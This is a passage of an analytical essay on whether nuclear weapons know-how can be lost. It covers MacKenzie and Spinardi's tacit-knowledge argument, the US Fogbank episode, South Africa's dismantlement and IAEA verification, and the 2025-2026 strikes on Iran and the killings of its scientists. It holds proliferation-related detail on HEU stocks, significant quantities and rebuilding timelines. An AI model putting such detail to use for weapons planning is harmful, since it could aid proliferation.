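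The claim is much weaker for a country like Libya, which did not even have a suitable missile. But Libya's scientists had not seriously tried to use the documents, so its case shows only that the documents did not help a country that was not ready to use them.

Some experts worried more about terrorists. One told Warrick and Slevin that a group without the means to build a modern weapon might want such a relatively simple design and could carry the bomb in a pickup truck. But the experts who said the papers contained most of the information needed to assemble a bomb assumed that the builder already had plutonium or HEU. Even a group that had stolen enough of either would need skilled people and workshops to follow instructions written for a weapons factory.

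## Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

States that received weapon designs still had to build up the skill to use them. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in 1995 that if people carry much of that skill in their heads, it might disappear when they retire or die. Most writers on nuclear weapons had taken for granted that the bomb could not be uninvented, and a group of prominent American scholars had compared its discovery to that of fire.

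### The argument in five steps

The chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* that reprints the article makes the reasoning easy to lay out:

1. Explicit knowledge that many people have copied will survive anything short of social catastrophe, so textbook physics is safe.
2. Tacit knowledge survives only while people practise it and pass it on in person.
3. Designing and making nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge.
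4. If design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, that knowledge could vanish.
5. A later builder would have to work it out again, which would not necessarily be easier than the first time.

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that a long break in weapons work could uninvent nuclear weapons only in a "qualified" sense. Someone building a bomb after the break would still have the physics, any surviving drawings and the knowledge that a bomb is possible. They compare such a builder to the archaeologists who taught themselves to make Stone Age flint tools but can't be sure that their methods match those of the original toolmakers. They do not argue that such a break is likely, or even desirable.

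The third step needs the most evidence. MacKenzie and Spinardi relied on the Manhattan Project, the Soviet and British copies of the American bomb, and what weapons designers told them.

### What the designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and the computing specialists who supported them. Neither researcher had a security clearance, so they asked how people designed weapons and did not ask about the features of particular ones.

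The interviewees talked at length about "codes", the computer programs that simulate a nuclear explosion. A modern American code had between 100,000 and a million lines. The interviewees said the codes could not capture everything important, so a newcomer could not simply run them and do without an experienced designer. They trusted the underlying physics, but nobody could solve all the equations for a real weapon, and one designer said that nobody could even write them all down. Every code therefore relied on approximations. One interviewee thought the codes explained 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half.

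Designers corrected the codes by comparing their predictions with the results of test explosions, though sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the actual yield came within 25% of it.

Experienced designers filled the gaps with judgement. They knew which parts of a code to trust, and how temperature, ageing or small variations in manufacture would affect a weapon. One tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but failed because the subject was "too dynamic". New designers took about five years to become useful. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another estimated about seventy. The first thought there had been no more than eighty at the peak, around 1976.

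The factories also depended on judgement. For one warhead, workers decided by eye when a metal surface was clean enough to bond, because no instrument did it as well. For each type of weapon, designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 requests a month to decide whether a nicked or scratched part was still usable. One weapons expert wrote that documentation had "never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication".

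MacKenzie and Spinardi advise taking some of this testimony "with a pinch of salt". Some of it was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and experts whose jobs are under threat have a motive to call themselves indispensable. The interviewees had also spent their careers on advanced warheads, designed so close to the limits of what would work that a small change could spoil them. Simpler, heavier weapons leave more room for error. The interviews are therefore good evidence about maintaining an advanced arsenal but weaker evidence about building a first bomb.

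### The exception for crude weapons

MacKenzie and Spinardi did not rule out that a crude device could be built quickly, and they thought South Africa's programme had taken such short cuts to some extent.

This concession makes the hypothesis narrower than the word "uninvention" suggests. After two idle generations, a state might have lost the ability to make a compact warhead with a predictable yield. It might still be able to make a heavy bomb that would probably work, and one such bomb could destroy a city. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accepted that control of fissile material had been the most prominent barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. They thought skill would matter more if states or terrorists could buy the material, which seemed a real danger after the Soviet Union broke up.

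Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, criticised the hypothesis in 2007 on different grounds. He argued that weapons skill belongs to many trades and that it changes over time instead of vanishing. MacKenzie and Spinardi's own evidence about factory workers supports his first point. Machinists, chemists and programmers can practise much of their craft in other industries, so more skill would survive a break in weapons work than the retirement of fifty designers suggests. But when a weapon depends on many trades, losing any one of them can delay it, as happened in the United States in the 2000s.

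### Three decades without a test

MacKenzie and Spinardi expected a ban on testing to cause some loss of knowledge, even if nobody disarmed. The United States has come close to such a ban. It carried out the last of its 1,030 nuclear tests on 23 September 1992. Congress then required the Department of Energy to maintain the weapons without testing, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The laboratories now replace ageing parts and rely on computer simulation and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

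American officials say they can keep the country's nuclear weapons reliable without explosive testing. TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, a Russian state news report, quotes the energy secretary, Chris Wright, telling a Senate committee in May 2026 that the heads of the laboratories had again certified the stockpile as reliable. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the laboratories and weapons plants, said it carried out more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year. President Trump ordered a resumption of nuclear testing in October 2025, but his administration had not said whether this meant explosions. An experiment that NNSA (2026) announced on 30 September used chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of other countries' small nuclear tests.

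The certificates are limited evidence because the people who sign them rely on the same judgement that might be fading, and nobody has exploded one of the weapons to check. The hypothesis also requires weapons work to stop, but the United States has kept its laboratories, its fissile material and a paid workforce. A designer who was thirty at the time of the last test is now sixty-four, so only one generation has passed, and MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested two. The American experience counts against their warning about test bans, at least for a country that spends heavily on alternatives to testing, but it is little guide to what would happen after disarmament.

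Some observers see a slower decline. Gusterson (2005), in *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns*, follows three generations of weapons scientists and describes the withering of their field, which he calls "involution". Buffett (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, reports that American designers had averaged six nuclear tests for each new type of weapon. She concludes that neither working conditions nor record-keeping at Livermore did much to pass on tacit knowledge. Buffett was an Air Force nurse writing a student paper at a military college, so her assessment carries less weight than a laboratory veteran's.

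Experts who oppose a return to testing also treat explosions as a source of knowledge. Losey (2025), in the *Defense News* article *Experts*, reports their view that if the United States tested, other countries would too, which would give them a chance to catch up. On this view, a halt to testing preserves an American lead because the United States learned so much from its tests before 1992.

### Relearning how to make Fogbank

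The United States lost some skill during this period, as its auditors documented. Fogbank is a material in the W76, a Navy warhead for submarine missiles. The government will not say what Fogbank is or what it does. The United States made it in the 1980s, stopped in the 1990s and dismantled the production plant, keeping only a small pilot plant.

In 2000 NNSA began a programme to refurbish the W76 warhead and needed more Fogbank. According to GAO, the agency "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". It had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left.

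NNSA recognised the problem at the start and made a sensible plan to open a new plant by March 2005, which left two years to relearn the process, and to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime. It also considered developing a substitute but dropped the idea because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The new plant opened about a year late, after a dispute over safety rules. Work at the pilot plant stopped for a time when money went to other weapons. In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches, and an emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them by September, when the first refurbished warhead was due. NNSA finished that warhead a year late.

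GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the Fogbank production problems | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute material | $23 million |
| Keeping the assembly plant and its technicians ready | $24 million |

NNSA rejected the auditors' wording. In answers that appear in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said it had not forgotten how to make the material. It acknowledged that the retirement of experienced staff had "further complicated" the restart. NNSA had a reputation to protect, but its account differs from the auditors' mainly over whether to call this a loss of knowledge.

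It is unclear how much the loss of know-how mattered. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which favours disarmament, argued that poor planning did at least as much damage, and GAO's timetable supports this. The plant and the warhead were each a year late. NNSA began making Fogbank successfully in the spring of 2008, about two years after the plant opened, so relearning took roughly as long as it had originally allowed. The $69 million was about 2% of the $3.1 billion that NNSA then expected the whole W76 programme to cost.

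The missing knowledge may not have been tacit. *Curating the Stockpile*, a comment by the disarmament group Nuclear Watch New Mexico on a Los Alamos article about the episode, sums up the solution as "It's the impurity, stupid!" If an impurity was the cause, someone could have written the explanation in a sentence, like the rule about gloves in Iran's centrifuge workshop, although engineers still had to discover it.

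Fogbank is good evidence that a weapons complex can lose a skill in less than a generation, even while the rest of it keeps working, and that a well-funded organisation can recover one such skill in a few years. A state that had closed its whole weapons complex would have to recover many skills, though it could work on several at once.

The episode weakens one part of the 1995 argument. In 2000 the laboratory's simulations could not show that a substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank, and the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests. By 2007 the simulations had improved enough for NNSA to start certifying a substitute, so they could do some of the work that had depended on test experience. But experienced people were still there to judge the simulations, and a later builder might have no such people.

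### Why rebuilding would still be possible

People who reject the idea of uninvention often say that the physics will always be in print. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this in the first step of their argument. The Nth Country Experiment is a harder objection for them, because its newcomers designed a bomb on paper with far less work than wartime Los Alamos had needed. That does not necessarily mean that making the parts would also be easier the second time.

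Another objection is that a state which keeps its material and facilities can rebuild. It can, but MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing about a state that had stopped both designing and producing weapons. The effect of lost skill also depends on how much material the state still has, because design work and the production of material can overlap, as they did in the Soviet project. A state that had destroyed its material and plants could relearn weapon design while it rebuilt them, so its lost skill might add no delay. A state with tonnes of civilian plutonium in store would have to wait only for the skill. Forgetting would therefore be most useful as a barrier in countries that had kept their material.

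An opinion piece on the website Common Dreams gives the pessimists a different answer, pointing out that nobody needed to disinvent the penny-farthing bicycle because people stopped riding it. Technologies usually end this way, but one weakness of the comparison is that the only government with a nuclear weapon would have a great deal of power over others, unlike the last owner of a penny-farthing.

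### Taking the whole system apart

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, accepts that no process can guarantee permanent disarmament. He thinks a state determined to rebuild its weapons, whatever the time and cost, would probably succeed. He asks how far a disarming state can raise the cost of rebuilding and reduce its own wish to try.

Ritchie treats a country's weapons complex as a system of materials, skills, institutions and meanings, the last being the shared beliefs that make people think the weapons are necessary. Governments have to keep recruiting staff, paying for factories and persuading politicians, or the system starts to break down. He borrows a distinction between "weak" and "strong" decline from research on how technologies end. In weak decline, a country stops making something but keeps everything it would need to start again. In strong decline, the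 materials are gone, the skilled people have left, and the connections between the parts are very hard to restore.

He describes disarmament as a matter of degree. A state could dismantle its warheads but keep the components, or it could also give up the means of production. It could go further and give up civilian reactors and enrichment plants, but that would conflict with the right to peaceful nuclear technology in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

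Ritchie's main example is the United States in the 1990s. After the Cold War, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, military careers in the field became less attractive and the laboratories lost experienced staff, although no government had decided to dismantle the nuclear weapons complex. Critics called this "erosion by design", and Washington then acted to reverse the decline. Ritchie takes the episode as a sign of how such a system could unravel, but it also suggests that a government can stop the process while it still has money, institutions and some experienced people. He calls his analysis speculative because no established nuclear-armed state has disarmed, though he says South Africa comes closest.

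Ritchie's account improves on the 1995 argument by including what governments want. He notes how hard it is to imagine Britain returning to slavery or chemical warfare, though it has the means for both. If Kemp is right that most states could build a centrifuge and choose not to build a bomb, a change in what governments want might protect a disarmed world better than forgetting would. But other governments would find such a change hard to verify. Inspectors can check material and factories, but not whether a former designer has forgotten anything, or whether a public that dislikes the bomb would still dislike it in a crisis.

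### Would a slower return to the bomb be safer?

A common worry about a world without nuclear weapons is that a crisis would start a race to rebuild them. A government that thought its rival could have a bomb within weeks would have a strong reason to move first. If every state needed years, other governments would have time to notice and respond, and a state would gain less by rushing. On this argument, losing the skill to build nuclear weapons makes disarmament more stable, even though states could still rebuild them.

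Some supporters of disarmament have hoped for "weaponless deterrence", in which states would give up their nuclear weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them, and the threat of rebuilding would discourage aggression. This works only if states can rebuild quickly. In a 2010 paper quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, Christopher Ford of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, doubted that they could. Some experts he interviewed thought that quickly and reliably rebuilding existing American designs, with staff who had never built or tested a weapon, "might scarcely be possible at all". Ford considered this a problem for weaponless deterrence, while Foreign Policy In Focus found it encouraging for disarmament.

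Both arguments depend on whether all states forget at the same rate. Slow relearning would give honest governments more warning of an open attempt to rebuild, but it would also leave them further behind a state that had secretly kept a team in practice and some HEU in store. Ford's experts were also talking about modern missile warheads, and a government in a hurry might settle for a crude bomb that an aircraft could carry. How much warning its neighbours got would then depend mostly on whether it had fissile material.

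## What did South Africa erase when it dismantled its weapons?

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all. It finished six by 1989, took them apart in 1990 and 1991, and shredded most of the design papers, but it kept the HEU. No other country has come as close to testing the uninvention hypothesis, but South Africa's break in weapons work has lasted less than forty years, which is shorter than the two generations MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested.

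### Six bombs without a test

In 1969 the Atomic Energy Board, the government's nuclear research body, set up a committee on using nuclear explosives in mining, and in March 1971 the minister of mines allowed secret work on the explosives. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), which inspectors compiled from programme records and interviews, says that the prime minister approved a limited weapons programme in 1974. In a 1995 conference talk, Waldo Stumpf, who headed the board's successor, the Atomic Energy Corporation, put the official change to a military purpose in about 1977. An American intelligence report in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* gives the date as 1973. Hymans counts five years, from 1974 to the first device in 1979, but the project took eight years if it is dated from the start of research in 1971.

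J. W. de Villiers, one of the Argonne-trained laboratory heads whom Carrigan mentions, told Albright that only three engineers had done the early design work. In his 1994 account, published by the Institute for Science and International Security, Albright also wrote that the evidence is against significant design help from Israel, South Africa's secret partner in other military work.

By mid-1977 the board had built a device that lacked only its highly enriched uranium. The pilot enrichment plant had just begun full operation and did not make enough for one bomb until the second half of 1979. The board completed its first device that November. The lack of fissile material therefore delayed the first bomb by about two years.

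The next delay had a different cause. In 1979 the government gave the work to Armscor, the state arms company, which built a factory called Circle near Pretoria and finished its first device there in 1982. Armscor did not complete a model that met its own standards until August 1987. Stumpf says Armscor built the later devices at a rate that matched the enrichment plant's output, and the plant stopped producing HEU for almost two years after an accident in 1979. But the IAEA attributes most of the delay to rigorous engineering tests for safety and security. The supply of HEU probably limited how many weapons Armscor could make, but Armscor would not accept one until the weapon met its engineering standards.

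South Africa never tested a bomb. It chose the simplest type, which the United States had used on Hiroshima without testing it first. According to the University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007), the designers at first thought they needed an underground explosion to check their calculations, but laboratory experiments later gave them enough confidence to do without one. They had also lost their test site in the Kalahari desert, which the government abandoned under diplomatic pressure after the Soviet Union and the United States discovered it in August 1977.

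The programme was small. Albright estimates that it employed about 100 people in the early 1980s, 20 of whom built the devices, and 300 by 1989. The University of Pretoria puts the workforce at about 70 and 230. Both say that only about half of the final workforce did weapons work. Stumpf put the total cost at less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million in 1995. Albright puts annual running costs at 10 million rand in the early 1980s and 20 to 25 million at the end, which adds up to far less over the decade, so much of Stumpf's total probably went on enriching uranium.

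### Dismantling in secret

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, when Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Cold War was ending. The weapons were now an obstacle to ending South Africa's international isolation. Many historians also say that the white government did not want to leave the weapons to the African National Congress (ANC), which was likely to win a democratic election.

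On 26 February 1990 de Klerk ordered Armscor to dismantle the six devices and an unfinished seventh, melt down the HEU and return it to the Atomic Energy Corporation. A committee under Stumpf approved the procedures, and a retired academic audited the work. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991, while Armscor still had some of the HEU. The last shipment left on the night of 5 to 6 September, ten days before the country's safeguards agreement took effect.

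The government did not disclose this. Stumpf argued that the treaty governs future conduct and did not oblige a new member to reveal a weapons programme it had already ended. He also told Albright that officials feared confrontational inspections like those Iraq was facing. At Circle, workers removed walls and broke up the concrete floor of the uranium workshop. An Armscor official explained that they wanted it clean enough for the government to plausibly deny the programme.

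The HEU still made the programme hard to keep secret. The corporation had declared a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal, as the safeguards agreement required, and the inspectors who arrived in November 1991 soon suspected that it came from a weapons programme. The IAEA kept its suspicions confidential, but the press learned of the stock, and late in 1992 the ANC accused the government of hiding more uranium. On 17 March 1993 de Klerk ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents. They finished on 23 March, and the next day he told Parliament that South Africa had built and dismantled nuclear weapons.

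### What remained in 1993

| Part of the programme | What South Africa did with it | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Six devices and parts of a seventh | Took them apart and destroyed or damaged the sensitive parts | Some damaged components |
| Design documents and software | Destroyed most of them | Some drawings, photographs and log books |
| HEU | Melted it down and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation | The stock, under IAEA safeguards |
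| Weapons factory | Cleaned it and passed it to Denel, a state company | Buildings and general-purpose machine tools |
| Test shafts | Filled them with sand and concrete while inspectors watched | Nothing usable |
| Pilot enrichment plant | Closed it in February 1990 and began dismantling it | A larger plant for reactor fuel |
| Staff | Kept most of them until the dismantling was over, then moved or dismissed them | Their skills |

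South African engineers stayed in practice at enriching uranium after weapons work stopped. The larger enrichment plant, which had at least fifteen times the capacity of the pilot plant, produced low-enriched uranium for a nuclear power station until March 1995. Stumpf reported that the corporation was also building a prototype for enriching uranium with lasers in part of the old pilot plant, under safeguards and for commercial use.

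*A curious conversion*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, examined whether the converted factory's new products could help another country's weapons programme and recommended monitoring them. The University of Pretoria says the factory closed in 1993, but Albright wrote a year later that Denel was still using the site, on a smaller scale than it had hoped.

About 400 people had worked directly on the weapons at some point. In the university's survey, most of those who joined another firm earned as much as before or more, but 84% of those who became unemployed, retired or started a business saw their income fall. Among those laid off, 71% were "very dissatisfied", compared with 8% of those their employer had transferred. In March 1994 a group of 16 threatened to sell secrets "to the highest bidder" unless they received better redundancy terms, and Armscor obtained a court order to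 stop them. The government had shredded the documents a year earlier, but former staff still had knowledge they could sell.

### What inspectors could and could not check

From 1991 the IAEA had to establish whether South Africa had declared all its nuclear material, and after de Klerk's speech it also had to assess the weapons programme. *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* points out that, of the country's three programmes, only the nuclear one had its dismantlement internationally verified, and that this happened after it was complete.

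For the material, inspectors could compare what had entered the pilot enrichment plant with what had come out:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the HEU + in the low-enriched uranium + in the depleted uranium + losses

The depleted uranium was the hardest to account for. It filled more than 270 cylinders, which held far more uranium-235 than the HEU did, and the plant had never measured it accurately because it had little value. If the cylinders held 1,000 kg of uranium-235 and the plant knew the amount to within 5%, the uncertainty would be 50 kg, or two significant quantities, even if all the HEU was accounted for.

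In 1992 the IAEA reported no evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but its calculations showed apparent discrepancies at both enrichment plants. Inspectors then went through thousands of operating records from the pilot plant, including those for periods when it was shut down, to work out how much HEU it could have made. By September 1993 they had reduced the discrepancy there to what they would expect from ordinary uncertainty. They gave the larger plant lower priority because it was designed to make only low-enriched uranium.

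The same uranium accounts are also evidence against an older suspicion. On 22 September 1979 a satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic, which some observers took for a South African nuclear test. Stumpf denied this and said that the first device received its HEU only in November. His denial alone would be weak evidence, but a test would have used up a bomb's worth of HEU, and the inspectors found no sign that any was missing.

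The bomb components were harder to trace. Inspectors matched serial numbers on surviving parts with the log books for the completed weapons. But nobody had recorded how Armscor took apart the first device or the experimental ones, or how much natural and depleted uranium the experiments had used. South African officials said they had regarded this uranium as ordinary metal. The IAEA therefore concluded only that it had found "no indication" of remaining sensitive components.

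Inspectors could not rule out that copies of the drawings survived. Harris, in *South Africa Nuclear Weapons and Secrecy*, describes the shredding as part of a wider destruction of state papers between 1990 and 1994, and says there is evidence that some nuclear records survived.

Shredding the papers made it harder to copy the bomb, but also harder for outsiders to check the programme's history. The inspectors also had to weigh secrecy against verification, and mostly favoured secrecy. They advised South Africa to destroy the remaining sensitive components, photographs and drawings so thoroughly that restoring an item would take at least as much time and money as designing or building it again. They asked it to keep the archive for three months in case they had more questions, and then to destroy that too. The plant's operating records contained no bomb design and were more useful for finding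 hidden HEU, and the corporation gave the IAEA copies of several thousand of them.

### Suppliers to the Khan network

In August 1993 South Africa made it a crime for its citizens to help anyone develop nuclear weapons. Engineers in the country nevertheless made enrichment equipment for the Khan network's Libyan order, and prosecutors later brought charges. In May 2004 diplomats named South Africa as one of the bases used by people selling to Libya, according to a chronology from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2011).

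These sales are good evidence that South African industry could still do demanding nuclear work, but weak evidence that anyone could still make a bomb. Libya was buying a centrifuge plant, whereas South Africa's own plants spun uranium gas (UF6) through stationary tubes, so its engineers had not needed to build fast-spinning rotors. Both kinds of plant handle UF6 and need precise metalwork that an ordinary engineering firm can learn.

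Officials may also have been watching the wrong people. The University of Pretoria study covered only staff who had worked directly on the explosives, and left out employees of the enrichment corporation, whose experience was closer to what Khan's customers wanted.

### The HEU that South Africa kept

The pilot plant made about 400 kg of uranium enriched above 80%, which contained at least 320 kg of uranium-235, or nearly 13 significant quantities. Most of this had gone into the weapons programme. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid countries without nuclear weapons from owning HEU as long as the IAEA can inspect it, so South Africa broke no rule by keeping the stock.

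South Africa also had reason to distrust foreign suppliers. In 1976 the United States stopped sending fuel for South Africa's research reactor, although the reactor was under safeguards, and it kept South Africa's advance payment until 1981. The pilot plant then made enriched uranium to replace the American fuel.

The United States has since urged South Africa to give up its remaining HEU, and South Africa has refused. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* describes the country as a target for governments and groups that want nuclear material. No official figure for the remaining stock is public, because the IAEA keeps each state's safeguards data confidential.

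### How quickly could South Africa have rebuilt?

If the South African government had changed its mind in the early 1990s, it could probably have had a weapon within about two years. Armscor had built its factory in 1980 and finished a device there in 1982, starting with designs and a small group of staff from the board. A decade later the staff were more experienced and the HEU already existed. Replacing the lost drawings would have taken some time, but many of the people who had made them were still working nearby. The main obstacle was that the HEU was under safeguards, so inspectors would probably have noticed if the government had taken it back.

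Someone who joined the programme at 25 in its last year would be 62 today, and a new team would have to start from published physics and whatever papers survived. The original team took about three years, from 1974 to 1977, to produce a device that lacked only its HEU. A new team might take longer, because the original team already had three years of research behind it and the support of a large nuclear laboratory. But the new team would know that the simple approach had satisfied its predecessors, and it would be relearning a crude weapon, which MacKenzie and Spinardi treat as an exception to their argument.

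South Africa would probably need longer to rebuild a weapon if it had also given up its HEU. Its pilot enrichment plant took about eight years from the start of construction in 1971 to produce enough for one device. Centrifuges might shorten that, if Kemp is right about how easily states can build them, but other governments could detect a new enrichment plant.

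## What did the attacks on Iran remove, and what did they leave?

South Africa took its own weapons apart and left its HEU where inspectors could check it. Since June 2025 Israel and the United States have tried to dismantle Iran's nuclear programme by bombing the plants that make fissile material and killing scientists who might know how to use it. Iran had no bomb and says its programme is peaceful. Before the attacks the IAEA had "no credible indication" of a coordinated weapons programme, according to The Straits Times' *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, a Reuters article of 7 October 2026. But Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, which no other country has done without also building nuclear weapons.

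Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the United States joined on 22 June, and the campaign ended after 12 days. The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but in late November they still had no agreement with Iran to end the war.

### Which plants did the attacks hit?

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (4 June 2026) covers 22 nuclear facilities that Iran has declared. The 2025 attacks affected seven that held nuclear material and a reactor under construction. Thirteen others, including the three units of the Bushehr nuclear power plant, were unaffected. The remaining facility is a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen.

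| Site | What the attacks did | What outsiders know of it now |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz, above-ground enrichment plant | Destroyed it in June 2025 | Out of action |
| Natanz, underground enrichment plant | Badly damaged it in June 2025 and hit its entrance buildings by March 2026 | Probably out of action |
| Fordow, underground enrichment plant | Badly damaged it in June 2025 | Probably out of action |
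| Isfahan, conversion and fuel plants | Hit four plants in June 2025 | Iran has not reported their condition |
| Isfahan, tunnel complex | Apparently did little damage | Probably holds much of the remaining HEU |
| Isfahan, new enrichment plant | Iran says the attackers hit it, but the IAEA's head doubts this | Nobody outside Iran has confirmed what it contains |
| Khondab | Damaged an unfinished reactor in June 2025 and a heavy water plant in both campaigns | Iran has not reported the reactor's condition |

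Iran told the IAEA about its new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. In March 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said "We know where it is", according to Fox News (2026). But by 13 November the agency had told its members that it did not know the plant's exact location, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

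The attacks probably stopped enrichment. Iranian officials have said it stopped because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In October 2026 not even Israel alleged that Iran was enriching, according to the explainer in The Straits Times. That is a pause of about 16 months, though inspectors have not been able to confirm it.

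### What is left of the uranium?

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% when the bombing began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the rest from Iran's reports and the plants' past output. At 60%, the stock contained:

440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

265 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

News reports often describe this as enough for ten nuclear weapons, but a significant quantity is only a planning figure, and a real bomb might need more or less.

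The uranium was also still a gas, enriched to less than the roughly 90% usually used in weapons. Iran would need working centrifuges to enrich it further, and some of the uranium-235 would end up in the waste. It would then have to turn the gas into metal, make the other components and fit the weapon to an aircraft or missile. The Khan network supplied Iran with a document on shaping uranium metal, but the document alone does not provide a workshop with trained staff. Experts cited by Fox News think the last stage of enrichment could take weeks under ideal conditions, and weaponisation would take longer.

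Nobody outside Iran knows how much of the stock survived, either. In March 2026 Grossi said the agency believed that "a bit more than 200 kg" was in the tunnels at Isfahan and that some was still at Natanz. The Isfahan material would contain about 120 kg of uranium-235, or roughly five significant quantities. His estimate rests partly on what inspectors knew before the war. AP (2026) describes a satellite image of a truck taking 18 blue containers into a tunnel at Isfahan on 9 June 2025, four days before the first attack. The containers are fairly easy to move, and satellite images from early 2026 showed the IAEA regular traffic around the tunnel entrance.

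The IAEA also cannot locate the 8,599.6 kg of uranium that Iran had at lower enrichment. This material contained at most about 386 kg of uranium-235, more than the 60% stock did, but Iran would need far more centrifuge work to make it useful in a weapon. The loss of the large plants therefore matters most for this material, since a few centrifuges would be enough for the 60% uranium.

That weakens the case for bombing enrichment plants to keep Iran from a first bomb. A raid works best before a plant has produced much, but Israel and the United States struck after Iran had accumulated its stock. Iraq was in a similar position in late 1990, when it planned to use HEU from reactor fuel and its weapons team was months behind its chemists. If Iran can reach its uranium, weaponisation is probably its slowest remaining step too.

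The attacks also ended inspectors' monitoring of the material. Inspectors had visited Iran's facilities almost daily until June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The only inspections between August and November 2026 were at Bushehr. Grossi wrote in November that the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. Fissile material is easier to control than knowledge largely because inspectors can count it, and they can no longer count this stock.

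Even before the attacks, the IAEA did not know how many centrifuges Iran had, because in February 2021 its inspectors lost access to the workshops that make and assemble them. This happened after President Trump had taken the United States out of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Iran may have some centrifuges in storage.

### Killing scientists as a policy

Israel has killed nuclear scientists on a scale with no close parallel in the other programmes described here. After the first night of strikes in June 2025, its military said that it had killed nine senior scientists and experts, whom it called "important centers of knowledge", as Perepechko (2025), in *Israel reported the elimination of 9 scientists in Iran*, reported. The total depends on who is counting:

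| Number killed | Period | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | First night, June 2025 | Israeli military |
| 11 | 12 days in June 2025 | Israeli military |
| At least 14 | June 2025 | Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France |
| Almost 20 | June 2025 | An American think tank, adding names from press reports |
| 20 | 12 in June 2025 and 8 in 2026 | Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister |

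The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* (2025) counts almost 20 nuclear scientists killed in the campaign. In April 2026 Netanyahu put the number at 12, according to Haqqin.az's *Нетаньяху* (2026), a news report in Russian, so the two evidently disagree about whom to include. No independent body has published a full list, and officials who want to show success have a reason to call a victim a weapons scientist.

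Zarka defended the killings in a June 2025 interview in Millennium Post, an Indian newspaper. He said Israel had killed the men "not because of the fact that they knew physics" but because they were personally involved in making a weapon. This justification is hard to apply to some of the later deaths. *Before winding down the war, US and Israel are determined to wipe* (Salem and Shalev, 2026), a CNN article from April 2026, describes the funeral of Mohammad Reza Kia. Salem and Shalev could find little about him beyond a few research papers and time as a doctoral candidate in nuclear engineering. They report that Israel appeared to be killing even low-level figures.

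An Israeli security source said that the targets ranged from laboratory staff to the factories that supplied the laboratories, and that the aim was "to cut off all the roots". This policy is broader than killing weapon designers. The attacks also killed many of the scientists' relatives. A strike on 13 June 2025 killed the 17-year-old son of Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, according to Dawn, and another killed Saber later that month.

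Supporters of Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists argue that the scientists were hard to replace. *The 9 Iranian Nuclear Scientists Israel Has Eliminated* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, says all nine had worked on the Amad Plan, Iran's nuclear weapons effort before 2003. Iran then scaled the work down and dispersed it. On this account, the nine were among the people best able to teach a new team what the old one had learned.

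The argument that killing scientists sets back a weapons programme depends on tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews give it some support, since American designers told them that good colleagues were few and took years to train. A smaller programme could lose a great deal of know-how if twenty experienced people died, particularly if several of them had the same skill.

Zarka told AP within days of the attacks that losing the whole group would set Iran back "by quite a number of years", but he gave no basis for the estimate. Dawn cited analysts who thought Iran had other scientists who could take over. Livermore's newcomers also managed a paper design in a few person-years without an experienced colleague to teach them. The deaths may have weakened Iran more in metalwork and explosives, where practice matters more, than in theory.

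The history of SPND, the military research organisation that Western governments accuse of preserving Iran's weapons knowledge, is a rough guide to what killing its leaders achieves. Most observers believe that Israel assassinated its founder, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in 2020. SPND carried on under other leaders until the attacks of February 2026 killed its chairman, Jabal Amelian. It survived Fakhrizadeh's death, but it may not have worked as well afterwards, because his successors may have lacked his skill.

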